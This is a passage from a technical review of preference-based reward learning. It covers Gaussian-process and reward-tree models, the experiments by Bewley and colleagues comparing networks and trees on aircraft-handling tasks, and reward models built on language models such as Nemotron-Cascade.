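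$$k(\Psi_i,\Psi_j) = e^{-\theta\lVert\Psi_i-\Psi_j\rVert^2} - e^{-\theta\lVert\Psi_i-\bar\Psi\rVert^2-\theta\lVert\Psi_j-\bar\Psi\rVert^2}.$$

The first term correlates the scores of trajectories with similar feature vectors. With $\theta = 1$, the term is 0.78 for vectors a distance of 0.5 apart and 0.02 for vectors a distance of 2 apart. The second term makes the variance zero at an arbitrary reference point $\bar\Psi$. This forces the score there to be 0, which fixes the constant that comparisons leave undetermined.

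The researchers model the judge's errors with a normal distribution, as Thurstone did, instead of a logistic one. The probability of choosing A over B is $\Phi\big((R(A)-R(B))/(\sqrt{2}\sigma)\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise.

After some answers, the distribution of scores is no longer normal, so the program approximates it by a normal distribution again. It first finds the most probable scores $\mathbf{f}$ for the compared trajectories by maximising

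$$\sum_{k} \log \Phi\!\left(\frac{f_{w_k}-f_{l_k}}{\sqrt{2}\sigma}\right) - \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{f}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{f},$$

where $w_k$ and $l_k$ are the winner and loser of comparison $k$, and $K$ is the matrix of kernel values. The first part is the usual negative log-likelihood with its sign reversed and a different curve. The second part penalises large or jagged scores, so they remain finite even if the judge never contradicts earlier answers.

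The program then measures how sharply the first part curves at that maximum. The new covariance is $(K^{-1}+W)^{-1}$, where $W$ is the matrix of the first part's second derivatives with the sign reversed. Strong curvature means that the answers determine the scores precisely, so the error bars shrink. A trajectory unlike any the person has compared keeps a wide error bar. The program uses these error bars to find the question with the largest information gain. As before, comparing two identical trajectories gives no information.

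In two simulated tasks with four features or fewer, the Gaussian process predicted choices better than a linear model when the hidden reward was a second-degree polynomial. When the hidden reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process caught up. In both tasks, choosing the questions also led to better predictions than asking random ones, but this result depended on a varied test set. Random actions produce mostly dull trajectories, and the researchers warn that random questions would have looked just as good on a test set full of such trajectories.

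They then asked ten people to teach a robot arm a kind of mini-golf with eight targets. Each person privately scored each target, and the robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. A reward linear in speed and angle is always highest at a corner of the range of possible shots, so it can never make a target in the middle the best one.

| Reward model, 15 questions each | Test answers predicted | Rating of the robot's best shot (1–9) |
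|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |

Each person answered five test questions, so the accuracies correspond to 37 and 31 correct predictions out of 50. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues report the differences as statistically significant, but the ratings are more convincing evidence. The task also suited their method, because it had only two features and a linear model was bound to fail.

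With more features, the computation becomes heavy. Trajectories are also rarely close to each other, so each comparison provides little information about other trajectories. The matrix $K$ gains two rows with each comparison, reaching 30 rows after 15 questions and 2,000 after 1,000, and the computation needed to invert it grows roughly with the cube of the number of rows.

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, justify these restrictions by saying that reward networks typically need tens of thousands of comparisons. That is too high as a general rule, since Christiano and colleagues needed only 700 for each simulated robot task, though this is still far more than 15. The 2023 paper also adds a variant for users who only want the single best trajectory in a fixed setting. When data were very scarce,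 the variant came closest to finding that trajectory, and it ran much faster than the original.

### Fitting a reward tree in four stages

The Bayesian linear models and Gaussian processes used in this work score whole trajectories, whereas a reward tree scores each step. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent can therefore use a reward tree as it would a neural-network reward model. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) introduced reward trees, and Bewley and colleagues refined them in their two aircraft papers.

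Each rule in a reward tree compares one feature with a threshold, and every step falls in exactly one leaf. If trajectory $i$ spends $n_{il}$ steps in leaf $l$, with reward $r_l$, the trajectory's return is $\sum_l n_{il} r_l$. A reward tree is therefore a linear model whose features, the counts of steps in each leaf, come from the data instead of a designer.

Fitting begins with the preference graph alone. Ignoring what happens inside the trajectories, the program gives each one a single return $g_i$ and minimises the usual loss:

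$$\min_{\mathbf{g}} \sum_{(w,l)\in\mathcal{L}} \log\big(1+e^{\,g_l-g_w}\big).$$

The program uses Adam with a learning rate of 0.1 and stops when the loss changes by less than 0.00001 between steps. If the judge is perfectly consistent, no finite returns minimize the loss, so the stopping rule determines how far apart the returns get. The program then rescales the returns to a standard deviation equal to the average trajectory length, which makes single-step rewards about 1 in size, and shifts the returns so that they all have the same sign.

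Bewley and Lecue had estimated these returns differently, by a least-squares fit to Thurstone's model. They had first tried the Bradley–Terry model, but it gave most trajectories a value near zero and a few a value thousands of times larger. The later papers did not have this problem with Bradley–Terry. The first study may have had it because the standard algorithms it tried usually produce the exponential of the score, which exaggerates large differences.

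In the second stage, the program turns returns into leaf rewards. It spreads each trajectory's return evenly over its $T_i$ steps and averages the shares of all the steps in a leaf:

$$r_l = \frac{\sum_i n_{il}\, g_i/T_i}{\sum_i n_{il}}.$$

Leaves that hold many steps from preferred trajectories get high rewards.

The third stage grows the tree from a single leaf. The program tries every leaf, every feature and every threshold halfway between two neighbouring recorded values, and keeps the best split. Bewley and Lecue chose the split that most reduced the variance of $g_i/T_i$ within the leaves, the standard criterion for regression trees. Bewley and colleagues instead minimised the 0-1 loss, which counts the preferences the tree predicts wrongly. They also tried the negative log-likelihood, but it took far more computation and overfitted. Growth stops at 100 leaves or when no single split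 lowers the 0-1 loss, so the program misses any pair of splits that would help only in combination.

Finally, the program prunes the tree. It removes rules one at a time, each time choosing the removal that does least damage, until only the root is left. Of all the trees along the way, it keeps the one that minimises

$$\ell_{0\text{-}1} + \alpha L,$$

where $L$ is the number of leaves. Bewley and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.005. They define the 0-1 loss as a count of wrong labels but plot it as a share, and the difference matters here. If the penalty applies to the share, an extra leaf has to correct more than five of 1,000 labels to be worth keeping. If it applies to the count, the penalty does little more than break ties.

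### A tree with three flights and one split

In an example with three flights, A, B and C, of four steps each, the judge prefers B to A and C to B. The first stage spaces the returns evenly. After rescaling, the returns of A, B and C are 0, 4 and 8, or 0, 1 and 2 per step.

With no rules, all twelve steps share one leaf with a reward of 1. Every flight then has a predicted return of 4, and the 0-1 loss counts a tie as an error, so the tree gets both labels wrong. Splitting on whether the distance to the other jet is below 50 puts six steps in a near leaf and six in a far leaf. The near leaf's reward is (1×0 + 2×1 + 3×2)/6, or 1.33, and the far leaf's is (3×0 + 2×1 + 1×2)/6, or 0.67.

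| Flight | Return from the first stage | Near steps | Far steps | Return predicted by the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3.33 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4.00 |
| C | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4.67 |

Both preferences are now correct, and the pruning stage keeps the split because removing it would make both wrong again.

The two criteria can select different splits even in this example. Suppose flight C used high thrust at every step and A and B never did. Splitting on thrust puts C's steps in one leaf and all the others in a second, which reduces the sum of squared deviations within the leaves from 8 to 2. Splitting on distance reduces it only to 6.67, so the variance criterion selects thrust. But the thrust split gives A and B the same predicted return, so one of the two labels is still predicted wrongly, and the 0-1 criterion selects distance.

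The example also shows a drawback of spreading returns evenly. Rewards of 3 for near steps and −1 for far steps would reproduce the returns of 0, 4 and 8 exactly. The averages keep the order but shrink the gaps from 4 to 0.67, because A's one near step lowers the reward of the near leaf even though A lost for being far away. Bewley and Lecue tried solving for the leaf rewards directly, but the results were brittle, with extreme rewards for leaves that only a very good or very bad trajectory had visited, sometimes for a single step.

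### Why gradient descent cannot choose the rules

Suppose a decision tree splits steps at a distance of 50, and the closest recorded distances on either side are 48 and 52. Moving the threshold to 51 leaves every step in the same leaf, so the loss doesn't change and its gradient is zero. When the threshold passes 52, a step switches leaves and the loss jumps. The split also can't change gradually from a rule about distance to a rule about thrust.

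Once the tree's rules are fixed, a trajectory's return is linear in the leaf rewards, so gradient descent could fit them as it would any linear reward. Gradient descent can't fit the rules themselves, so the program searches through splits one at a time and uses a substitute objective at each stage. Training a network adjusts all its weights together to reduce the loss on preferences, but no stage of tree fitting does this for the whole model.

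### Reward trees learned from people

Bewley and Lecue tested their original method on four small simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, landing a spacecraft, driving a car to a goal, and crossing a maze with lava to reach food. Each test used 600 to 620 labels, about an hour of a person's time. When an oracle labeled a fixed set of trajectories, the agents performed as well as an agent trained on the true reward in two tasks and slightly worse in the other two.

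With labels from 62 people, the trees still worked for the pendulum and the spacecraft but failed for the maze and the car. In the maze, most recorded trajectories that reached the top third went on to the food. Spreading credit evenly along each trajectory therefore gave the whole top third a high reward, and the agent stopped there. The car always started facing right, and most successful recorded drives went straight ahead. The tree therefore penalised leaving a narrow corridor around the starting line, and the agent sometimes stayed in the corridor when the goal was behind it. This is the causal confusion that Tien and colleagues found in networks. The trees' readable rules did not prevent it, but the researchers could trace the car's behaviour to particular ones.

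In another experiment, one person labelled behaviour while the agent was learning. In the landing task, a reward frozen after 100 episodes favoured being near the ground at any speed, and the agent crashed. When the person spread the same number of labels over more episodes, the tree gained a penalty for descending faster than 0.55, and the agent landed softly.

In these online tests, the labelling rate rose over time, whereas Christiano and colleagues used a falling rate. Bewley and Lecue pointed out that a constant rate gives pairs of early trajectories more chances of being compared. To give every pair the same chance, a run with 600 labels and 20 batches of ten episodes needs one label in the first batch and 59 in the last. Bewley and Lecue then favoured trajectories with a high or uncertain return, measuring uncertainty by the variance of the estimates within each leaf, so that the judge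 would catch behaviour that the tree overrated.

### Trees with soft rules

Gradient descent can train a tree if its rules are gradual. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, replaced each yes-or-no rule with a probability of going left,

$$p_i(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma\big(k(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}+b_i)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $k$ sets how sharp the rule is. Every step reaches every leaf to some degree. If $P_l(\mathbf{x})$ is the product of the probabilities along the path to leaf $l$, the reward is

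$$R(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_l P_l(\mathbf{x})\, r_l.$$

For example, if the first rule sends a step left with probability 0.9 and the next rule sends it left with probability 0.8, the leaf at the end of that path contributes 72% of its reward. A small change in any weight now changes the reward a little, so the whole tree can be trained in one stage with the same negative log-likelihood loss as a network.

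Kalra and Brown tried two kinds of leaf for their decision trees. One learns a probability for each value on a fixed list of possible rewards, and the other interpolates between a minimum and a maximum reward. The interpolating leaf worked much better when there were more than two levels of reward. With either kind, someone must specify the range of rewards in advance.

After training, the reward from a soft decision tree can be either the probability-weighted average of all leaf values (the soft reward) or the value of the most probable leaf (the hard reward). A person can trace only the hard reward to a few decisions, but training fits the soft reward, and the two can differ. If a leaf worth 1 has a probability of 0.51 and a leaf worth 0 has a probability of 0.49, the soft reward is 0.51 and the hard reward is 1.

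| Task | Measure | Soft tree | Hard tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, usual start | Average return, out of 200 | 190.9 | 200.0 | 156.3 |
| CartPole, start at the track's edge | Average return, out of 200 | 8.8 | 7.7 | 20.7 |
| Grid of digits 0–3 | Share of the best possible return | 98.1% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Grid of digits 0–9 | Share of the best possible return | 97.3% | 92.9% | 97.7% |
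| Breakout | Mean of the middle half of scores | 29.3 | 16.6 | 48.9 |
| BeamRider | Mean of the middle half of scores | 94.9 | 64.1 | 254.9 |

The grid results are for interpolating leaves. For the two Atari games, Kalra and Brown trained trees with and without a penalty for sending most inputs the same way, and the table gives the better result. The soft tree's plain average on Breakout, 83.5, was higher than the network's 58.3, but its standard deviation of 131 shows that a few very good runs produced it.

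The best case for readability is CartPole, in which an agent slides a cart to balance a pole. The hidden reward is 1 for each step in which the pole is nearly upright and the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre. In the training data, the pole nearly always fell long before the cart had gone that far, so a tree with three rules learned about the pole's angle and almost nothing about the cart's position. Kalra and Brown could see this in a plot of each rule. Agents trained on this reward did perfectly or nearly so from the usual start, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem, but they failed when they started at the edge of the track. Agents trained on the neural network's reward failed there too, but nobody could have predicted that without training them. However, Kalra and Brown could tell which rule was missing because they knew the hidden reward, and someone working with a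 human judge would have to notice the gap without knowing it.

Inspection also revealed errors in the Atari trees. The Breakout tree rewarded screens with many bricks missing instead of the moment the ball hits a brick. The BeamRider tree gave no reward for the yellow flash that appears when an enemy ship is destroyed, apparently because the screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life. Agents trained on either the BeamRider tree or the network moved to one side of the screen and never fired.

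Soft rules are harder to read than the rules of an ordinary tree because each one combines every input. Bewley and colleagues gave this as their reason for rejecting trees trained by gradient descent. With CartPole's two inputs, a person can plot each rule as a map. The tree for the digits 0 to 9 has 15 rules, each with a weight for every pixel of a 28-by-28 image, or about 11,800 weights in all. Kalra and Brown saw some patterns in this tree but found it hard to say exactly how it sorted the digits.

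## Neural networks against reward trees in aircraft-handling experiments

Bewley and colleagues measured how much worse agents perform on three flying tasks when a readable tree replaces the reward network. They ran the same learning process with a neural network, a tree grown to minimise the 0-1 loss, and a tree grown to minimise variance. On every task, agents trained with the network typically flew best, followed by those trained with the 0-1 trees.

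### The tasks and their hidden rewards

In Follow, the agent joins a jet that flies straight and level. In Chase, it trails a jet that flies erratically and has to keep it in sight. In Land, the reference is an imaginary jet in the ideal landing position, at zero altitude on the centre line of the runway with its nose slightly raised. The agent starts at a random altitude, pitch, roll and sideways offset, from which landing is always physically possible.

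The oracle's reward for Follow is a weighted sum of distance, closing speed and up error. For Chase it is

$$R(\mathbf{x}) = -|d - 20| - 10\,l - 5\rho - 100\,[h < 50],$$

where $d$ is the distance between the jets, $l$ is the angle between the agent's nose and the direction of the other jet, $\rho$ is the size of the roll angle and $h$ is the altitude. The square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. A step at a distance of 30, with $l$ = 0.3 and $\rho$ = 0.4, gets −10 − 3 − 2, or −15. The same step at an altitude of 49 gets −115.

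Land's reward has 15 terms. Eleven of them are plain weighted features:

- heading error and roll, with a weight of 1 each
- pitch error, with a weight of 0.5
- the rates of pitch, roll and yaw, with a weight of 0.25 each
- g-force, with a weight of 0.1
- sideways offset, altitude and change in thrust, with a weight of 0.05 each
- thrust, with a weight of 0.025

The other four are fixed penalties. The jet loses 1 for moving away from the landing point, 2 for climbing, 1 for being more than 10 units off to the side, and 10 for touching the ground before the runway.

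The reward models received the same 30 features in every task. These describe the jet's position and orientation relative to the reference, its motion, the state of its engines, and the change in many of these quantities since the last step. The oracle used only three of the features in Follow, four in Chase and thirteen in Land, so part of the problem was to work out which ones mattered.

Bewley and colleagues make no claim that the simulator, which uses simplified physics, is realistic.

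### What stayed the same and what did not

Each run lasted 200 flights and used 1,000 labels from the error-free oracle. The group did ten runs for each combination of task and reward model, or 90 in all.

The agent was the same throughout. It predicted the results of its actions with an ensemble of five networks, each with four hidden layers of 200 units. Bewley's group froze these networks before reward learning began, so the agent's knowledge of the physics did not depend on which reward model it used. Before each action, the agent refined its plan in ten rounds of 20 candidate action sequences.

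The group made the network version by replacing only the part of the tree-learning program that fits the reward model. The new part used the baseline's mini-batch update and rescaling instead of estimating returns, growing a tree and pruning it.

Each agent chose its actions using its current reward model, so a network and a tree soon had different flights to learn from. A reward model that quickly leads to sensible flying also gets more comparisons between sensible flights. The experiment therefore compares complete learning processes, which is what an engineer would choose between, but it can't show which model would do better on identical training data.

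### The regret results

The oracle regret ratio (ORR) is the share of the true-reward agent's advantage over random flying that an agent loses by using the learned reward. Bewley and colleagues report the median and the lowest value from each set of ten runs:

| Task | Value | Network | Tree, 0-1 splits | Tree, variance splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | Median | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| | Lowest | −0.010 | 0.057 | 0.158 |
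| Chase | Median | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| | Lowest | −0.051 | −0.011 | 0.065 |
| Land | Median | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |
| | Lowest | −0.030 | 0.011 | 0.010 |

In Follow, the typical network agent flew as well as an agent with the true reward, while the agent with the typical 0-1 tree lost 12% of the advantage. In every task, splitting on the 0-1 loss gave a better median than splitting on variance. In Land the difference was only 0.012, and the best variance tree did slightly better than the best 0-1 tree.

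The negative median in Chase means that the typical network agent's advantage over random flying was 3% larger than the true-reward agent's. The network can't represent the task more accurately than the formula that defines it, so its reward must have been easier for the planner to use. The planner looks ten steps ahead, half the length of a Chase flight, and tries a limited number of action sequences. A reward that gives earlier signs of later success could help it.

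The table shows nothing about bad runs, because the lowest ratio belongs to the best run. The group's plots over time also leave out the worst runs, since they show only the median and the middle half. Anyone who could train only one agent would want to know how bad the worst run was.

The two papers also define the ratio differently. The 2022 paper uses each agent's median return and the 2023 paper uses the average, yet the numbers are identical. The difference matters in Chase, where rare dives below the safe altitude, which incur a penalty of 100 per step, would lower an average but hardly affect a median.

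### How the agents flew

Bewley's group also plotted 500 flights by the agent from the best run of each model. In Follow, the agent with the 0-1 tree made a single banked turn, then levelled out. Its flights looked almost the same as the network agent's, and both turned slightly earlier than the true-reward agent. The variance tree's agent sometimes never reached the reference jet and did not reliably level out. In Land, all the learned rewards led to a somewhat higher approach than the true reward.

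In Chase, the 0-1 tree's agent went below the safe altitude in 8 of its 500 flights, or 1.6%. That agent came from the best of ten runs, so the usual rate may be higher. The group gives no matching count for the network or the true reward, so it is hard to tell whether the tree caused the dives or the planner would have made them anyway.

### Better predictions without better flying

The trees ended up with about 20 leaves in all three tasks. Those that split on variance tended to grow quickly and then level off or shrink, while those that split on the 0-1 loss grew more slowly. Bewley and colleagues take this as a sign that the 0-1 trees are less likely to overfit when labels are few.

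In Follow and Land, the 0-1 trees predicted the direction of more preferences correctly than the networks did, but their agents had more regret. The researchers conclude that reproducing the preferences and learning a good policy are different problems. This is true, but the measurement also favoured the trees, because it counted errors on the labels the models had been fitted to, and only the trees minimise that count directly. Each model's errors also came from its own agent's flights, so the models were not tested on the same pairs.

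The shared test set, with 200 flights per task, allows a fairer comparison. Bewley and colleagues varied how much the true-reward agent planned, from 1 to 50 rounds and from 4 to 50 candidate sequences, so the flights ranged from nearly optimal to barely better than random. On these flights, the 0-1 trees generally matched the true reward better than the variance trees did, both step by step and in how they ranked whole flights. The networks were sometimes slightly better than the 0-1 trees and sometimes no better. The trees' lead in predicting preferences did not carry over to new flights.

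A tree's reward is constant within each leaf, which may also hinder the agent. If a leaf covers distances from 45 to 70, the planner gets no extra reward for closing from 70 until it passes 45. The tree can still rank whole flights correctly, because better flights spend more steps in higher-reward leaves. Kalra and Brown suspect something similar in their Atari experiments, where they attribute the poor results of hard, single-leaf rewards to the reward being too sparse.

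The group also mapped the reward models for each task, placing models close together if they ranked the shared flights similarly. In Follow, the ten networks formed a tight cluster near the true reward. The three kinds of model overlapped in Land, which means they ranked flights in broadly similar ways, but were more distinct in Chase. Models further from the true reward tended to produce worse agents, but there were exceptions.

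### Fewer labels, fewer flights and worse judges

Bewley and colleagues then varied one condition at a time, with five runs each for the network and the 0-1 tree. For both, performance did not drop much with only a quarter of the labels or a quarter of the flights, and it hardly improved beyond 1,000 labels or 200 flights.

Cutting labels and cutting flights test different things. With 250 labels on 200 flights, each flight is in an average of 2.5 comparisons instead of ten, so the data cover a wide range of flights but contain little information about how they rank. With 1,000 labels on 50 flights, the oracle compares 82% of all possible pairs, so the ranking is nearly complete but covers few flights. Both models still worked under either reduction, which is encouraging.

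Both models tolerated a noisy oracle with an error rate of up to about 20%, as measured on the shared test flights. The error rate during training was probably higher, because the test flights vary widely in quality, while a practised agent's flights are similar and so harder to tell apart.

The group also tried a short-sighted oracle that gave less weight to the earlier steps of a flight, and the models again performed well. This bias may matter little in these tasks, since a jet that finishes in the right place has usually flown sensibly on the way there.

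The network outperformed the trees in most of these tests. Averaged over the three tasks, its lead tended to shrink as conditions got harder, except in how well the models ranked flights when the oracle was noisy. The trees' results also changed more smoothly and varied less between runs. Bewley's group concludes that trees are at least as robust as networks and perhaps slightly more so. The evidence that they are more robust is thin, because it comes from five runs per condition and the network's lead may have shrunk only because its higher starting performance left more room for decline.

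### Tracing a reward back to the labels

A tree's main advantage is that people can check what it has learned. Bewley and colleagues demonstrate this on the Chase tree whose agent had the lowest regret. The tree has 17 leaves and uses all four of the oracle's features in roughly the right way. It contains the exact altitude limit of 50 and gives a low reward below it.

Reading the rules also shows what the tree has missed. The ideal distance is 20, but the lowest distance in any rule is 43.3. The distance rules therefore treat a jet 5 units from its target the same as one 20 units away, and don't discourage the agent from flying too close. The researchers suspect that too few labels compared flights at short range, and suggest that choosing the comparisons more carefully might help.

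The tree also uses features that the oracle does not, which the group calls a sign of causal confusion. One of these, closing speed, may be useful. The tree penalises positive values, which mean that the jet is falling behind, so the planner could respond before the distance has grown much. The agent using this tree did slightly better than the one using the true reward.

The tree's rewards had a correlation of 0.90 with the oracle's over all the steps flown in training. One leaf is a clear error, and it holds a single step, from flight 77, at a distance of more than 73. This poor step got a high reward because a leaf's reward is the average of what its steps inherit from their flights, and flight 77 was the eighth best of the 200. A network can make a similar mistake, but nobody could trace it to a single step.

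The tree can also explain a whole flight's score. Flight 191 passed through four leaves. Its reward rose over the first 16 steps as the jet closed to between 43.3 and 73 units, then fell sharply when it dropped below 50. The researchers turned this into a short text listing which rules applied at which steps. They suggest that a trainee pilot could use such a text to understand a score.

The most detailed trace shows why one region below the altitude limit, containing 30 steps from four flights, has a low reward. Forty-nine labels compare a flight that entered this region with one that entered the neighbouring region, and the oracle always preferred the flight in the neighbouring region. Examples from Bewley and colleagues identify the four flights as numbers 18, 21, 47 and 48, all from the first quarter of training. Because the 49 labels come from only four bad flights, they are weaker evidence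 for a safety rule than their number suggests. A program that discarded old labels to keep up with the agent might have lost all 49.

### Whether the gap narrows on complex rewards

Bewley and colleagues point out that the network's lead shrinks from Follow to Chase to Land, as the true reward gets more terms and more sudden jumps. The difference in median regret between the network and the 0-1 tree is 0.120 in Follow, 0.070 in Chase and 0.036 in Land. In their results they call this a possible trend that needs further experiments, but in their conclusion they state it as a finding.

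The best runs support this less clearly. The differences there are 0.067, 0.040 and 0.041, so the lead stops shrinking after Chase. Three tasks are also too few to separate the effect of reward complexity from that of everything else that changed. In Land, the target doesn't move and flights can end early. Random flying may also score differently there, which alone would change the regret ratio.

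Land may not have the least linear reward either. It has the most jumps, but the largest is 10, and 11 of its 15 terms are plain weighted features. Two of Chase's four terms are non-linear, and one of them is a jump of 100.

The trend may arise partly because trees can represent some reward formulas more easily than others. Follow's reward changes steadily with three features, and a tree can only approximate each slope in steps. If 20 leaves divided the three features equally finely, each feature would get fewer than three levels. But a tree can represent a penalty for flying below 50 with a single rule.

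Kalra and Brown found the opposite pattern with their soft trees, which roughly matched a network on pole balancing and on grids of digits but fell behind on Atari games. In their experiments, the inputs became more complex, going from two numbers to stacks of screen images. The two results are compatible, because a tree can probably cope with a complicated formula if someone supplies the right features but has more trouble when it has to find the features itself.

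### Which side the design favours

Several choices probably helped the trees. Bewley and colleagues found the trees' settings by informal search but took the network's from earlier work. They also used a single network instead of the usual ensemble. The network had little time to learn from the last labels, whereas each new tree was fitted to all the labels. A better-tuned network might have had a larger lead.

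The engineered features helped both models, but probably helped the trees more. Each rule in a tree tests one feature, and each term in the oracle's formulas depends on one of the 30 features. If the inputs had been the raw positions of the two jets, a tree would have needed many rules to approximate even the distance between them, while a network can learn to combine coordinates. Kalra and Brown criticise the tree method for needing hand-made features, which they say makes it impractical for images.

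Other choices probably helped the network. Follow's linear formula is awkward for a tree to represent. The oracle in the main experiments made no mistakes, which benefits a network with no protection against overfitting. Choosing one split at a time also limits the trees, and Bewley and colleagues name this as something to improve.

The order in the table might also depend on the kind of agent. When the group tried a model-free agent on Follow, the variance tree seemed to do best of the three models in short runs and worst in long ones. They had no time to check this on the other tasks.

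The network's lead in Follow is large enough that it is probably real. In Land, the difference is 0.036, and better tuning of either model could easily change it.

### Human judges and later work

No pilot judged any of these flights. Bewley and Lecue had earlier trained reward trees on human labels, and trees trained on survey labels worked in two of four simple tasks, but they did not compare the trees with a neural network. Bewley and colleagues planned to test the aircraft method with human preferences. The abstract of Bewley's doctoral thesis, *Tree Models for Interpretable Agents*, awarded in January 2024, still lists thorough user evaluations in real-world domains as future work. Nobody appears to have repeated the aircraft comparison since, with or without human judges.

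In the nearest experiment with a human judge, *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025) trained a quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors, to fly continuous vertical loops. One person watched 1,064 pairs of clips and gave 1,000 usable answers, and the whole process took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The experiment used an ensemble of five neural networks as its reward model and did not test a reward tree.

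The same person had also written a reward formula for the task. Leaving out ties, the formula agreed with that person's choices on only 60.7% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The agent trained on the human answers could nevertheless fly the loop in simulation and on a real drone. The clips lasted 1.25 seconds, so many pairs may have been nearly equal, and a single judge is a small sample. Still, in the aircraft experiments the formula and the judge agreed completely by design. If formulas usually match people this poorly, a model that recovers a formula may not capture a pilot's preferences.

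Merk and colleagues think the formula failed because people judge a manoeuvre as a whole, by its smoothness, timing and visual impression, which are hard to express as a score for each step. This would be a problem for both trees and networks, which scored each step separately in the aircraft experiments. The researchers also note that a person can see the shape of a flight but not quantities such as rotation rates or energy use. Land's oracle penalises thrust and g-force, which a pilot watching a replay would need instruments to see.

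Their results also suggest that a standard network baseline can be improved. With 1,000 simulated labels, the baseline reached 55% of the score of an agent trained on the hand-written reward, and their own method reached 88%. Their method takes account of the networks' uncertainty, rewards exploration where the networks disagree, and resets the worst network before each update. Each method was run only three times and the results varied widely, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

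In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) look for readable rewards without using trees. They cite reward trees as an earlier approach but train a small network with one hidden layer. They collected 350 human comparisons of a simulated ground robot's routes around obstacles, and for each choice the judge also ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The network learned to predict both the choice and the reasons. When they added the learned reward to the task's own reward, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 77.5% of runs, up from 67.5%.

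The predicted reasons indicate what the judge cared about, but they don't explain how the network computed the reward. The reward and the reasons are separate outputs of the same hidden layer, so the network can predict "safe clearance" correctly and still base its reward on something else. In a tree, the rules a person reads are the ones that produce the reward.

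## Reward models built on language models

A language model trained to predict the next word in a huge amount of text already turns any passage into numbers that reflect its content and style, so engineers don't have to design features for text comparisons. To make a reward model, they replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, then train the modified model on preference labels with the usual negative log-likelihood loss.

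### One score per response

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers called a hidden state at each token. Each hidden state depends on all the tokens before it, so the last one can reflect the whole prompt and response. If $\mathbf{h}_{\text{last}}$ is that hidden state, the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$r(x,y) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_{\text{last}} + b.$$

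*CRISP* (2026) uses this formula to build reward models for judging cultural propriety, and Lambert's *Reward Modeling* calls the design the most common one. The model also produces outputs at every earlier token, but the standard recipe discards them, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes.

In the aircraft work, a flight's return was the sum of its step rewards. A text reward model scores the response as a whole, so it can account for how the parts fit together, for example when a correct calculation is followed by the wrong conclusion. But the policy then gets only one number for a response that may be hundreds of tokens long, and that number doesn't show which tokens raised or lowered the score.

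The new layer is much smaller than the language model. Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, has hidden states of 2,048 numbers, so a linear scoring layer needs only 2,049 weights, while the language model has more than a billion. Almost everything the reward model can detect therefore comes from the language model.

### The Nemotron-Cascade recipe

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe in full a reward model that they used to train reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion weights. They started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open 72-billion-weight model already trained to follow instructions, and added a linear layer. They used AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, with a learning rate of 0.000002 and batches of 256 pairs. Training made one pass, or *epoch*, through 82,000 pairs, or about 320 gradient steps. They also tried longer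 schedules, but one epoch worked best.

The researchers took about 46,000 of the pairs from two public datasets with human labels, after removing ties from the larger one. They generated others to make the task harder. If the preferred response usually comes from the stronger of two language models, a reward model can do well just by recognising that model's style. The researchers therefore took good responses from a weaker model and bad ones from a stronger model. To get a bad response from the stronger model, they rewrote the prompt to be slightly off topic, had the model answer the rewritten prompt, and paired that answer with the original. Asking the stronger model directly for subtly wrong answers did not work.

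The choice of base model clearly affected results on RewardBench, a widely used test of whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Reward models built on Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion weights scored 92.0, 93.2, 93.6 and 95.2. A response's style affected the smaller models' ratings more than its quality did. A newer 14-billion-weight model, Qwen3, scored 91.7 with its reasoning mode off and only 46.4 with it on, worse than guessing. Wang, Lee and colleagues suspect that its developers had optimised it for mathematics and code at the expense of general preferences.

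### Why one pass is common

The aircraft baseline draws 640,000 times from a set of at most 1,000 labels, while the Nemotron-Cascade reward model trains on each pair once. The aircraft network starts from random weights, so it has to learn from the labels how every feature affects the reward. A pretrained language model can already represent whether an answer is polite, relevant or correct, so it mainly has to learn which of these qualities the judges preferred. A few hundred training steps can be enough.

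Training on the same pairs more than once is also riskier for a large model. A model with 72 billion weights trained on 82,000 pairs has almost 900,000 weights per pair, so on a second pass it may recognise particular responses instead of learning what made one better than the other. Lambert gives overfitting as the reason for stopping after one epoch.

A reward model can train on the same text several times in a single epoch. For InstructGPT, an early chatbot model from OpenAI, people ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Nine responses make 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. When the developers shuffled these pairs into the dataset, the reward model overfitted. Lambert explains that they solved this by putting all the pairs for a prompt into the same batch and averaging their losses.

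One epoch is a convention, and the evidence for it is mixed. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, trained reward models with several base models, datasets and settings. For each of 18 combinations of base model and data, they picked out the best reward model, and eight of these had trained for two epochs. Extra epochs did not necessarily harm the policies trained with these models either. Three recipes from 2026 also use more than one pass:

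| Work | Base model | Learning rate | Pairs per batch | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
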